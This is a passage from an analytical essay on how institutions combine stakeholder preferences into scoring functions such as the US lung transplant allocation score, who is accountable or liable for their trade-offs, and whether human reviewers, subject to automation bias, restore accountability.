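Vineis and colleagues wrote the reward functions for both experiments themselves, using simple assumptions about what each party wants, and added random noise. No bank, applicant or parent took part. They also assumed that people would answer honestly and left strategic behaviour for later work. The experiments therefore test how the rules behave once preferences are known, not whether real stakeholders would accept the compromises.

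The framework also still requires a choice of rule, since whoever sets the weights on accuracy, profit and fairness largely determines which compromise is chosen. Because the program rescales each measure to run from the worst rule in the comparison to the best, adding a poor rule could change which one ranks first, just as adding patient C did.

### Reporting disagreement

An institution can also decline to reduce everyone's views to one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that gives each option a distribution of utilities, so that an answer everyone finds mediocre can be distinguished from one that half the users love and half hate. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot responses and others the less harmful. Differences between responses accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in estimated utility when the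 method was trained only on the helpfulness ratings, and 77 per cent when it was trained only on the harmlessness ratings. When it was trained on both, the figure fell to 53 per cent, which revealed the conflict between the two criteria even though the method had been given no information about it.

The information helped with safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues examined prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. One version of the new method, which marks down answers with widely spread utilities, made the same error for 13 per cent. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. But marking down disputed answers is another aggregation rule, and it would also lower the score of the Pell Grant answer, which divides users.

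Benthall and Shekman discuss a stricter form of restraint, a partial ordering, which ranks one option above another only when there is enough agreement. It would rank patients A and B above C but leave A and B unranked relative to each other. This shows the disagreement, but it would not tell a transplant team which of the two should get the heart. Reporting disagreement is more practical when a board sets policy, because the board could see which pairs of patients change places under different rules and concentrate on those.

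### Somebody chooses the rule

The theorems and experiments narrow the choice of aggregation rule but do not settle it. Someone who thinks strong needs should outweigh mild preferences has a reason to add utilities, while someone who worries that people will exaggerate their preferences has a reason to use the median. More survey data would not resolve these disagreements, because they are about fairness and how far to trust people. Benthall and Shekman cite Seth Baum's argument that the designer's choice of aggregation rule is necessarily a moral one.

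Designers could let others choose the rule for combining preferences, since Bachmann and colleagues' argument for setting group weights democratically also applies to the rule itself. But a vote on the rule needs its own rule, and Ines, Karl and Ruth could disagree about that one too. At some point a person or body has to decide on its own authority. For the heart survey, this was an OPTN committee, which kept control of the final weights. When an analyst pools everyone's answers and fits one model with the default settings, the analyst makes the choice and may not realize it.

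## What accountability requires and who can meet it

An analyst who makes a moral choice without noticing it will struggle to explain it to the patient who lost out, but somebody should still have to explain it and face questions about it. Political scientists call roughly this accountability, though speeches and annual reports use the word for almost anything good about an organization. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compares this loose usage to a dustbin and defines accountability more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organization, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

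The consequences may be a fine, a forced resignation or bad publicity, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen can only expose a failure and leave parliament to act. But Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information.

By this definition, a transplant network that publishes its weights is transparent but not yet accountable, since nobody in particular has to examine them or can demand a reply. Surveying patients doesn't make it accountable either, because a survey lets people influence a decision beforehand, and accountability concerns what the network then did with their answers.

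### Accountability, blame, liability and cause

Suppose a hospital buys a function that ranks patients for intensive care beds. Its weights come from a survey of a hundred local people. An analyst at the software company notices that the function counts age twice, but says nothing because a deadline is close. A patient who should have been first in line dies waiting for a bed.

The survey respondents contributed causally, because their answers helped produce the ranking, but nobody would blame them. The analyst is morally responsible. The company is liable, since employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence. The hospital's chief executive, who started the week before, is accountable. An inquiry can demand that the new executive explain a purchase somebody else made, and can end the executive's career over it.

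In practice the same person often fills several of these roles. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that anyone who is to blame for a harm should almost always have to account for it, and that those harmed should almost always have a place in the forum. A forum may also reasonably call on people who did nothing wrong if they hold a senior position, have the money to compensate victims or can best explain what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against the common mistake of confusing responsibility with liability. If the company in the example paid the family and nobody explained the death, the legal claim would be over, but the function might still be counting age twice.

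### What each party controlled and could foresee

Five kinds of people are usually involved with a learned utility function, though one organization may fill several of the roles.

| Party | Controlled | Could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | Their own answers | Little about the combined weights, and sometimes not even how anyone would use them |
| Analysts | The attributes, questions, scales, model and aggregation rule | Which groups would gain or lose, if they ran simulations |
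| Body that adopted the function | The final weights, the start date and whether to use the function at all | Whatever the simulations showed and critics warned of |
| Vendor | The software, its default settings, updates and documentation | Faults that testing or other customers had revealed |
| User, such as a doctor | Whether to follow the result in one case | Facts about one patient that the function lacks |

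Dividing responsibility between analysts and users leaves some cases that nobody handles. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, point out that analysts have to set rules in advance for the general case. Decision makers know many of the exceptions but often can't state them as rules. Each side may then assume that an awkward case is the other's responsibility. In their example, a manager who plans delivery routes by hand leaves some slack, which gives drivers room to adapt. An algorithm that minimizes distance removes that slack. Drivers can then lose their rest, even if the manager never asked for that and the analyst never knew they were resting.

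### The responsibility gap argument

If everyone involved controlled only a part, perhaps nobody is to blame for the whole:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. No one person controlled or foresaw the trade-offs in a learned utility function.
3. So nobody deserves blame for harm that those trade-offs cause.

A harm of this kind leaves a responsibility gap, meaning that someone seems to deserve blame but nobody meets the conditions for it.

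*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to computing and added three other barriers to accountability: developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer, and software companies keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later updated these barriers.

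Matthias (2004) reached a similar conclusion in *The responsibility gap* by considering how machines learn. People are normally responsible for what they control. A manufacturer's manual describes what a machine will do, and the operator answers for using it. The owner of a candle is responsible if it burns a house down, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. A machine that goes on learning after its sale may fit neither case. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, missing an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

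Few of the functions in health care work like that lift. The lung score changes only when the OPTN changes it, and anyone can read its weights. Matthias contrasts neural networks with older expert systems, whose rules people can inspect and correct at any time. A published list of weights is more like an expert system. Reward models for language models are more like the neural networks, since nobody can read a trade-off directly from thousands of internal features. For a score with a few public weights, the second premise has to rest on the number of people involved.

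### Objections to the argument

Thompson argued for judging each official's responsibility by what that official caused and whether they acted knowingly and freely. Blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone equally, distorts the idea of responsibility.

Describing the harm precisely also helps, as Thompson (2014) recommends in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*. Perhaps no single person caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but investigators may well find out who neglected the usual precautions during drilling. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen a particular crew's mistake, because competent managers expect mistakes of that kind and guard against them. The same advice applies to a score. Even if no one can say who caused the shortage of transplants for type O patients, it should be possible to say who checked the simulated results for each blood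 type.

The argument also depends on an ambiguity about control. The second premise is true if it means that nobody controlled the whole function. But the first premise is plausible only if partial control is enough for partial blame. Three people who rob a bank together are all to blame, although each controls only part of the robbery. The conclusion then no longer follows, because analysts and boards each control a good deal of the function.

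Shared blame may still seem too small for the harm. Thompson accepts that the harm in a disaster can exceed the total blame its contributors deserve. If five people each make a minor slip and a hundred patients miss a transplant, five mild reprimands will not satisfy the families. However, some of the harm not covered by blame may be bad luck. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Society bears the loss because nobody was at fault.

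A further objection is that adopting a function is itself an act. A board may not be able to predict how a function will rank every patient, but it can predict that some rankings will be bad. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, call the outputs of systems that keep learning "foreseeably unforeseeable". A board that adopts such a system without testing it, or without a way to stop it, knowingly risks other people's lives. If the board tested the system thoroughly and watched the results, it may deserve no blame for a harm that nobody could reasonably have expected.

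Finally, some roles carry duties whether or not the person in them is at fault. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) discusses the philosopher Daniel Tigard's view that there is no technological gap, since people already assign responsibility in complicated cases. Pet owners, for example, have to answer for damage that they could neither foresee nor directly control. In German hospitals, the head physician is legally responsible for a department and the management for its staff and equipment. These examples show that a society can decide in advance who will explain and who will pay, but having such a duty doesn't make someone blameworthy. A careful dog owner who pays for a bite has done nothing wrong. Tigard's objection therefore doesn't refute the conclusion about blame, but it makes that conclusion much less troubling.

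Bleher and Braun prefer to speak of diffusion. Several people could take responsibility, and a gap opens when the institution fails to settle which of them will, much as bystanders at an accident may each expect another to call an ambulance. Diffusion describes public scoring systems better than the idea of a machine beyond anyone's control. Even Matthias has stressed power as well as technology. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. In such cases, it may be clear who made a decision, but no forum is strong enough to make them answer for it.

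### Whether some gaps are welcome

John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. When two patients need the same heart, one must go without. Whoever chooses may feel guilty for years, and others may look for a scapegoat. Delegating the choice to a machine could reduce these harms, although Danaher doesn't recommend it for every hard decision.

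Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) go further in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*. They argue that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for a person even if it causes no distress, so there is some reason to welcome responsibility gaps outside tragic cases too. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* takes the more moderate position that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

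The relief that Danaher describes is valuable. A surgeon who doesn't have to choose between two dying patients is better off, and may treat both of them better. But when a score determines the choice, the tragic decision moves to the people who set its weights. They may be better able to bear it, because they have more time and don't know which patients will lose. A patient who lost out may also want an explanation and a correction more than a culprit. Danaher's argument is a good reason to spare individual doctors from blame, but a much weaker reason to excuse an institution from explaining its policy.

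### "We only applied the community's weights"

A board can also try to pass responsibility to the people who answered its survey. If a patient asks why distance counted for so much, the board might reply that it only applied the community's weights. The reply has some merit, since evidence of what the public wants is a good reason to choose one set of weights over another.

But respondents cannot answer for the result. They have no obligation to explain themselves, and no forum can question them. Even if one could, each could defend only their own view. In the earlier example, Ines wanted a weight of 0.4 on urgency, so if she were asked to justify the average of 0.53, she would have to defend a number she thinks is wrong.

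Voters, like survey respondents, don't have to justify their choices, but they elect representatives who must justify their decisions. Because survey respondents have no such representatives, the institution that commissioned the survey must justify the decisions based on it.

The phrase "the community's weights" also hides decisions. The lung exercise of 2020 produced two overall sets of weights, and the committee departed from both. An institution that wants to answer for a function therefore needs to have made several decisions itself and recorded them at the time:

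- whose answers it used, and which affected people it failed to reach
- which attributes it left out, and why
- how it combined the answers, and which patients would change places under another reasonable rule
- where the final weights differ from the survey, and the reasons
- what it expected to happen to each group of patients, in figures that later results could contradict
- who would watch the results, and what would make them act
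- which objections it overruled, and why

The timing matters because an institution can always find reasons afterwards that fit whatever happened. It also matters that the people responsible are named. Thompson criticizes the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, for blaming a general "failure of imagination" and for writing that "information was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it, which left readers unable to tell which jobs to redesign. Thompson would give named overseers the task of monitoring an organization's structure and recommending changes. If the organization then fails through the combined mistakes of many people, it will at least be clear who was responsible for overseeing its structure.

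### Answering for the lung score

The blood type error shows the value of a written forecast. Before the score took effect, analysts simulated how it would affect each blood type. According to UNOS, the non-profit that then ran the network under a government contract, the three-month monitoring report found that the share of transplants going to type O patients had fallen, contrary to the simulation. Without a forecast on record, officials could have assumed that the new policy was working as intended.

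The OPTN then took public comments for two weeks, and the Board approved new points on September 22, 2023 (OPTN, 2023). *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (2025) reports that the error in the simulation was discovered only later. The network could therefore correct the policy before anyone knew whose mistake had caused the problem. Whether anyone deserves blame depends on whether the modellers skipped checks they should have made. Nobody can cite the community's weights as a defence, because the 2020 exercise never asked participants how to convert blood types into points.

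The network was less convincing about the size of the harm. It estimated that type O patients had received about 35 fewer transplants than expected in the first three months. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the network's six-month report kept the figure at 35, although the old points had stayed in force until late September. At the same monthly rate, the total by then would have been about 77. A team at the University of Colorado calculated 138. The true rate may have varied, and the network and the Colorado team may have used different baselines, but a forum with the power to ask questions should have been able to get the difference explained.

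It is easier to see who did what in the 2026 reweighting. HRSA pressed for action, the Lung Committee supplied the figures and advised against using them, and the Board voted. Each can blame one of the others. But the Board had the final vote and had seen the simulation results, so by the test of control and foresight it bears the largest share of responsibility for the new weights. HRSA also bears some, because pressure from an overseer makes refusing harder.

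HRSA's part in the decision also weakens it as a forum. It would normally question the Board, but here it would be judging a decision it had asked for. Patient groups and ISHLT can question and condemn the change but cannot impose consequences. Bovens doubts that interest groups are full forums because they lack this power. Congress and the courts are more independent of the decision, but neither routinely examines the weights in an allocation score.

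Some of the possible harms were foreseeable from the committee's simulations when the Board voted, and more evidence has appeared since. According to RT Magazine, the *Chest* study of geography found that policies emphasizing distance push type O patients further down the list. The new weights also cut the maximum points for blood type from 5 to 4.7. In a comment that the OPTN published with the proposal, Neeraj Sinha pointed out that no published analysis has measured the combined effect of the three changes made to type O priority since 2023. Sinha also argued that a policy that took six months to come into force can hardly have been an emergency. The network may have needed some of that time to reprogram its system, but it could have invited comments during those months.

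The Board has until May 2027 to decide whether to keep the change. In its public summary, the OPTN predicts shorter journeys, simpler logistics and better compliance, but gives no figures. Out-of-sequence offers were already falling, so a further fall would not show that the new weights caused it. To make the decision testable, the Board would have to state in advance what result counts as failure.

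### Who has to pay

The European Union's 1985 rules on defective products left it unclear whether software counted as a product. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. To get compensation, injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

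The directive also makes that proof easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers remain liable for defects caused by updates they control.

A score that miscalculates distances would be an obvious basis for a claim. A score that correctly gives distance a weight of 15 per cent is harder to challenge because it works as designed. The claimant would have to show that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but not discrimination on its own. Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. National law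 still governs claims that a hospital or doctor used a system carelessly. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Product claims depend mostly on state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the federal government for negligence but exempts discretionary policy choices, so a patient who sued over HRSA's part in setting the lung weights would probably fail. Courts can still push officials to reconsider a rule without awarding compensation. In November 2017 a lung patient in New York sued the government over a rule that offered donor lungs first within local areas, and the network soon replaced those areas with a 250-mile circle.

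Proving causation would be a problem under any of these laws. Suppose 1,000 type O patients were waiting and the error deprived them of 138 transplants. Any particular patient would have about a 14 per cent chance of being one of the 138. Civil courts usually require claimants to show that they were more likely than not harmed by the error, so none of the 138 could prove their case, even if everyone agreed that the error had harmed that many people.

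### Sharing responsibility between clinicians and developers

Smith and colleagues think the usual arrangement treats doctors unfairly. Software companies describe their products as advice and leave the doctor responsible for whatever follows. But the companies freely choose to sell tools meant to influence treatment, and they can foresee that the advice will sometimes be wrong and that doctors will sometimes follow it. Smith and colleagues conclude that companies owe patients a duty of care, and that warning users fulfills only part of it.

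One example is a research system, never used on patients, that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma because hospitals had treated them so intensively that fewer of them died. If a hospital had relied on the system, a hurried doctor might have sent one of these patients home. The doctor should have known better, but the company supplying the system should have expected some doctors to make this mistake.

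Employers usually pay the damages in such cases, but Smith and colleagues argue that it still matters whether the doctor takes the blame, because a lawsuit can damage a doctor's career and a company with nothing to lose has less reason to fix its product. They want doctors, hospitals and companies to agree on criteria before anyone uses a system, and then to divide responsibility case by case. The company would answer as a group, because it would be nearly impossible to trace a bad result to one programmer.

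Their argument depends mainly on opacity, and they concede that it would be weaker if doctors could understand how a system reached its advice. Published weights remove some of that opacity, but a doctor who can read the weights still can't change them. Lack of control is therefore a better reason than lack of understanding to limit a doctor's responsibility for a score like the one for lungs. Focusing on control also makes the public body that adopts the weights more important than it is in their account, since it may have more control than either the doctor or the programmer.

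Bleher and Braun propose that designers build in ways to monitor and control a system, that patients and staff take part in its design, and that hospitals prepare for errors with clear standards, complaints procedures and support for those harmed. Taking part in design gives patients and staff influence, but it does not make anyone accountable to them in Bovens's sense. A complaints procedure comes closer if whoever hears the complaints can demand answers and changes.

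Both papers also suggest risk pooling, in which the parties share the cost of harm, for example through a common insurance fund. This would help with the 138 missing transplants, because a fund could pay every type O patient who was waiting at the time, without anyone having to identify which of them lost out. But careless developers might pay no more than careful ones, so contributions should rise with a developer's record of errors.

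### Duties of loyalty and care

Fiduciary duties could hold designers to a stricter standard than a contract would. The law imposes these duties on doctors, lawyers, trustees and company directors, who act for people unable to check their work. Loyalty requires a fiduciary to put those people's interests first, and care includes being well informed before acting. Benthall and Shekman explain that such duties are useful where no contract could cover every situation in advance. That is the case for a function that will rank patients its designers have never met.

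The European Union's Data Governance Act already imposes duties of this kind on certain services that help people control their personal data. Benthall and Shekman take no position on which other systems the law should cover, but they describe what compliance would involve. Designers would have to identify the people they serve and assess those people's interests before deciding how to combine those interests. Following instructions might not be enough, because on one reading of loyalty a fiduciary must serve people's best interests even when their instructions are incomplete or mistaken. A designer with that duty could not justify their choices just by citing the survey.

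The duty of care could also apply to choices that analysts make by default. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company that uses the time people spend on its service to measure how much it benefits them. A court that knew the research on addiction might call this negligent. An analyst who pooled everyone's answers using the standard settings, without checking how that affected minorities, might likewise have breached this duty.

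Loyalty is harder when the people served compete with one another. A doctor can put one patient first, but a transplant network serves everyone on the list, and giving a heart to one patient means withholding it from another. Trustees and company directors face similar conflicts, and the law imposes a duty of impartiality on them. They may treat people unequally, but they must not let self-interest or favouritism influence how they balance the interests. A vendor would breach this duty if it adjusted the weight on distance to please the hospitals that buy its software. A board that honestly thought distance should count for 15 per cent instead of 10 would still be impartial, so a patient who disagreed would need a forum that could make the board reconsider.

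## Whether human review restores accountability

Many institutions have a simpler answer for a patient who objects to a ranking: the function only advises, and a doctor makes the decision and can explain it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person reviews each result before it takes effect.
2. The reviewer is able to reject the result and does not simply follow it.
3. People who are free to reject a result are answerable for accepting it.
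4. So someone is answerable for every decision the function supports.

To be able to reject a result in practice, a reviewer needs time to look at the case, information about how the result arose, enough competence to notice a mistake, and an employer who will not punish disagreement. A nurse who has thirty seconds per patient and sees only a total score lacks the necessary time and information, even if hospital policy gives the nurse the final word.

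### Whether reviewers catch bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

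Training doctors to be critical does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3 per cent for their reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others.

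In both experiments, part of the gap arose because correct advice helped. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made accuracy lower than with no advice.

The harm can be much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI prediction. The predictions improved the experts' estimates overall. The rate of automation bias, in which an expert who had been right alone adopted the program's mistake, was about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

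An experiment in hiring and lending comes closer to a learned utility function, because reviewers could see how much importance the program gave to different attributes. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Two-thirds also saw the program's grade for each applicant and the importance it gave to attributes such as education and age. One version of the program ignored gender and nationality. Another strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and the researchers warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

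The professionals followed the discriminatory program as readily as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women, while those with the discriminatory program favoured men, even though they had the information and authority to correct for its bias.

The reviewers did not reliably follow the program either. Even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more money by always following the program. Their own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices just as much with a program as without one, so human review added their biases to the program's.

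Other experiments have found far more deference. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which people picked three of five job candidates to interview after seeing recommendations with varying degrees of racial bias. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) reports that recruiters follow such recommendations 90 per cent of the time. Because the results vary this much, an institution that relies on human review has to measure how often its own reviewers defer.

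More information can help people review a system's advice. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* evaluated a program that prioritizes chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service. Some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with it at first but soon became comfortable doing so, partly because they could also see each patient's history and earlier images. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more direct remedy on 72 doctors who received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it wrong. Doctors who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, produced by three other language models, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't. But such ratings require a correct answer to compare against, and no benchmark can supply one for how much weight a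 utility function should give to distance.

### Advice on moral choices

Machines can also influence judgements that have no right answer to check against. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Conitzer and colleagues (2020) gave people random feedback on how they were deciding whether patients should receive a donor kidney. The participants thought that an AI system had assessed them, and the researchers found some evidence that the feedback shifted their judgements.

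*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) reports a larger experiment on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both answers, depending on how the researchers worded the question. Participants' judgements moved towards whichever advice they read, and they underestimated its influence. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could identify both the adviser and the advice. Those people had probably paid the most attention, so the effect on everybody may be smaller. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, though it did not affect every kind of decision.

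As *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) points out, most of this evidence comes from single encounters in a laboratory. A doctor who sees the same score every day might learn where it goes wrong, or might stop thinking about it. Either way, a reviewer who agrees with a ranking after seeing it provides little independent evidence that the ranking is fair. Reviewers could provide better evidence by writing down their own ranking before seeing the system's.

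People may also use a machine to get a result they would rather not ask for openly. In one experiment in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants earned more if they reported higher die rolls. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than a fifth were honest when they could delegate the reporting to a machine by choosing a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

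Cheating at dice is very different from allocating organs, but the finding suggests a reason to write weights down. To publish a weight for distance, a board has to state the trade-off it wants. If it instead asks a vendor to "improve efficiency", it could end up with the same ranking without ever having said which patients should wait longer. A doctor who reviews the ranking one patient at a time is unlikely to discover that trade-off.

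### Whom jurors blame

Reviewers who disagree with a program also take a legal risk. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose cancer patient was harmed. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as large, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany, and included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The table gives the average ratings.

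| AI advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(For German doctors who accepted the unusual dose, the paper prints 60.07, but its other statistics imply 6.07.)

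Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice, but that doctor had departed from both normal practice and the program's advice. The first and last rows isolate the program's effect better, because the patient received the standard dose in both. In 2020, Americans rated that dose 1.22 points lower if the program had advised against it. By 2023 the difference had shrunk to 0.42, and among German doctors it was 0.24, which could be due to chance. Agreeing with the program still protected doctors somewhat from criticism, at least among the general public.

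Jurors seem more likely to hold radiologists liable for missing something that an AI system found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, and half did when an AI system had also missed the bleeding. Nearly three-quarters did when the system had found it.

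Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later study of 282 people, in which the radiologist's procedure affected judgments of liability. The radiologist always overruled a correct AI warning. Nearly 75 per cent of participants found a breach of duty if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the warning, compared with 53 per cent if the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

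These cases were hypothetical and the patient was harmed in every one, so participants never judged a radiologist who overruled a false alarm and spared someone a needless test. Unlike the participants, real juries deliberate and hear experts from both sides. Still, doctors who expect to be judged this way have a reason to follow advice they doubt. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, warns that disagreeing with AI has become too risky for doctors, and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result.

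### The moral crumple zone

Such a doctor is in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As the nearest human, the operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the system and the organizations behind it.

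One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. Many early accounts blamed the operators, although the designers had chosen what the light would show.

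Something similar could happen with the intensive care function that counted age twice. The family of the patient who died would meet the doctor who approved the ranking, but probably not the analyst who noticed the error or the manager who bought the software.

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, defend the seemingly opposite view that clinicians cannot hand their responsibility to a tool. They draw on the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, who held that medicine has its own internal morality. Clinicians publicly commit themselves to the good of the sick, and that commitment includes deciding what should be done for a particular patient. A program can't make such a commitment, because it doesn't understand moral norms or take responsibility for anything. Clinicians may have a duty to consult an accurate program, but not to obey it.

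The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Omeljančiuk and colleagues also say that clinicians who cannot decline a recommendation cannot sensibly be accountable for its consequences. They call it a crisis for the profession when clinicians keep all the blame but lose the power to decide. They object, for example, to software that moves straight to the next case when a doctor agrees but requires a justification when the doctor disagrees.

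The point about tools is sound, but the board that adopted the weights and the company that wrote the software are still answerable for their own decisions.

Doctors seem willing to accept a great deal of responsibility, within limits. Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026), in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, interviewed 11 Dutch cardiologists and 20 patients about a planned system for ruling out heart disease. Ten of the cardiologists and 11 of the patients thought the clinician should remain fully responsible. But one cardiologist made an exception for strict rules, such as one that requires a certain action whenever the score is above 6. The cardiologist said that a doctor under such a rule would be in a "straitjacket" and no longer responsible.

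The ranking of patients waiting for lung transplants resembles that rule. A transplant doctor can answer for refusing a lung, but only the OPTN's Board can answer for the order in which patients are offered one.

### Disagreeing with a weight

Now suppose that reviewers could change the order. Two lung patients differ only in urgency and in how far the lungs would travel. The table shows each patient's ratings on these two attributes, from 0 to 1, and the scores those ratings produce under the weights used before and after the May 2026 change.

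| | Nearby patient | Distant patient |
|---|---|---|
| Rating for waiting-list survival | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Rating for placement efficiency | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Points under the 2023 weights (25 and 10) | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Points under the 2026 weights (23.6 and 15) | 20.6 | 19.3 |

Under the current weights, the nearby patient comes first. If a reviewer notices that somebody entered the wrong hospital and corrects the nearby patient's placement efficiency rating to 0.5, that patient's total falls to 14.6 and the distant patient moves ahead. Any other reviewer with the same facts should make the same correction.

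A reviewer might instead accept all the facts and move the distant patient up because they think 15 points is too much for distance. That view is reasonable, and the Lung Committee shared it when it opposed the change, but the reviewer would be replacing a public trade-off with a private one. Another reviewer might think distance should count for 20 points, and the order of patients would then depend on who was on duty. The nearby patient could challenge the Board's published weight but could not know that a reviewer had used a different one. Overruling a forecast is less of a problem because later events can often show who was right.

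Reviewers who disagree with a public weight can report this to the board without acting on it. If most of them would move the more urgent patient up in cases like this one, the board has evidence that it should reconsider. Defenders of discretion might reply that some public weights are bad, and that the people who see their effects should not have to wait for a board to act. That reply has force, especially when a board has acted in a hurry, but a reviewer who believes that a weight is seriously unjust can openly refuse to apply it and pass the case to a colleague. Unlike quietly changing the order, an open refusal gives a forum something to examine.

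### Legitimate grounds for overruling

The clearest ground for departing from a score is to correct a wrong fact. Adding a missing fact is nearly as clear a ground if it bears on something the function already values. For example, a new infection may reduce a patient's chance of surviving a transplant, and a doctor who takes it into account is applying the public trade-off to better information. Doctors may also depart from a score when a patient is unlike the people its designers studied. One cardiologist in the Dutch interviews made this argument about risk scores that add a point at age 65 but not at 64.

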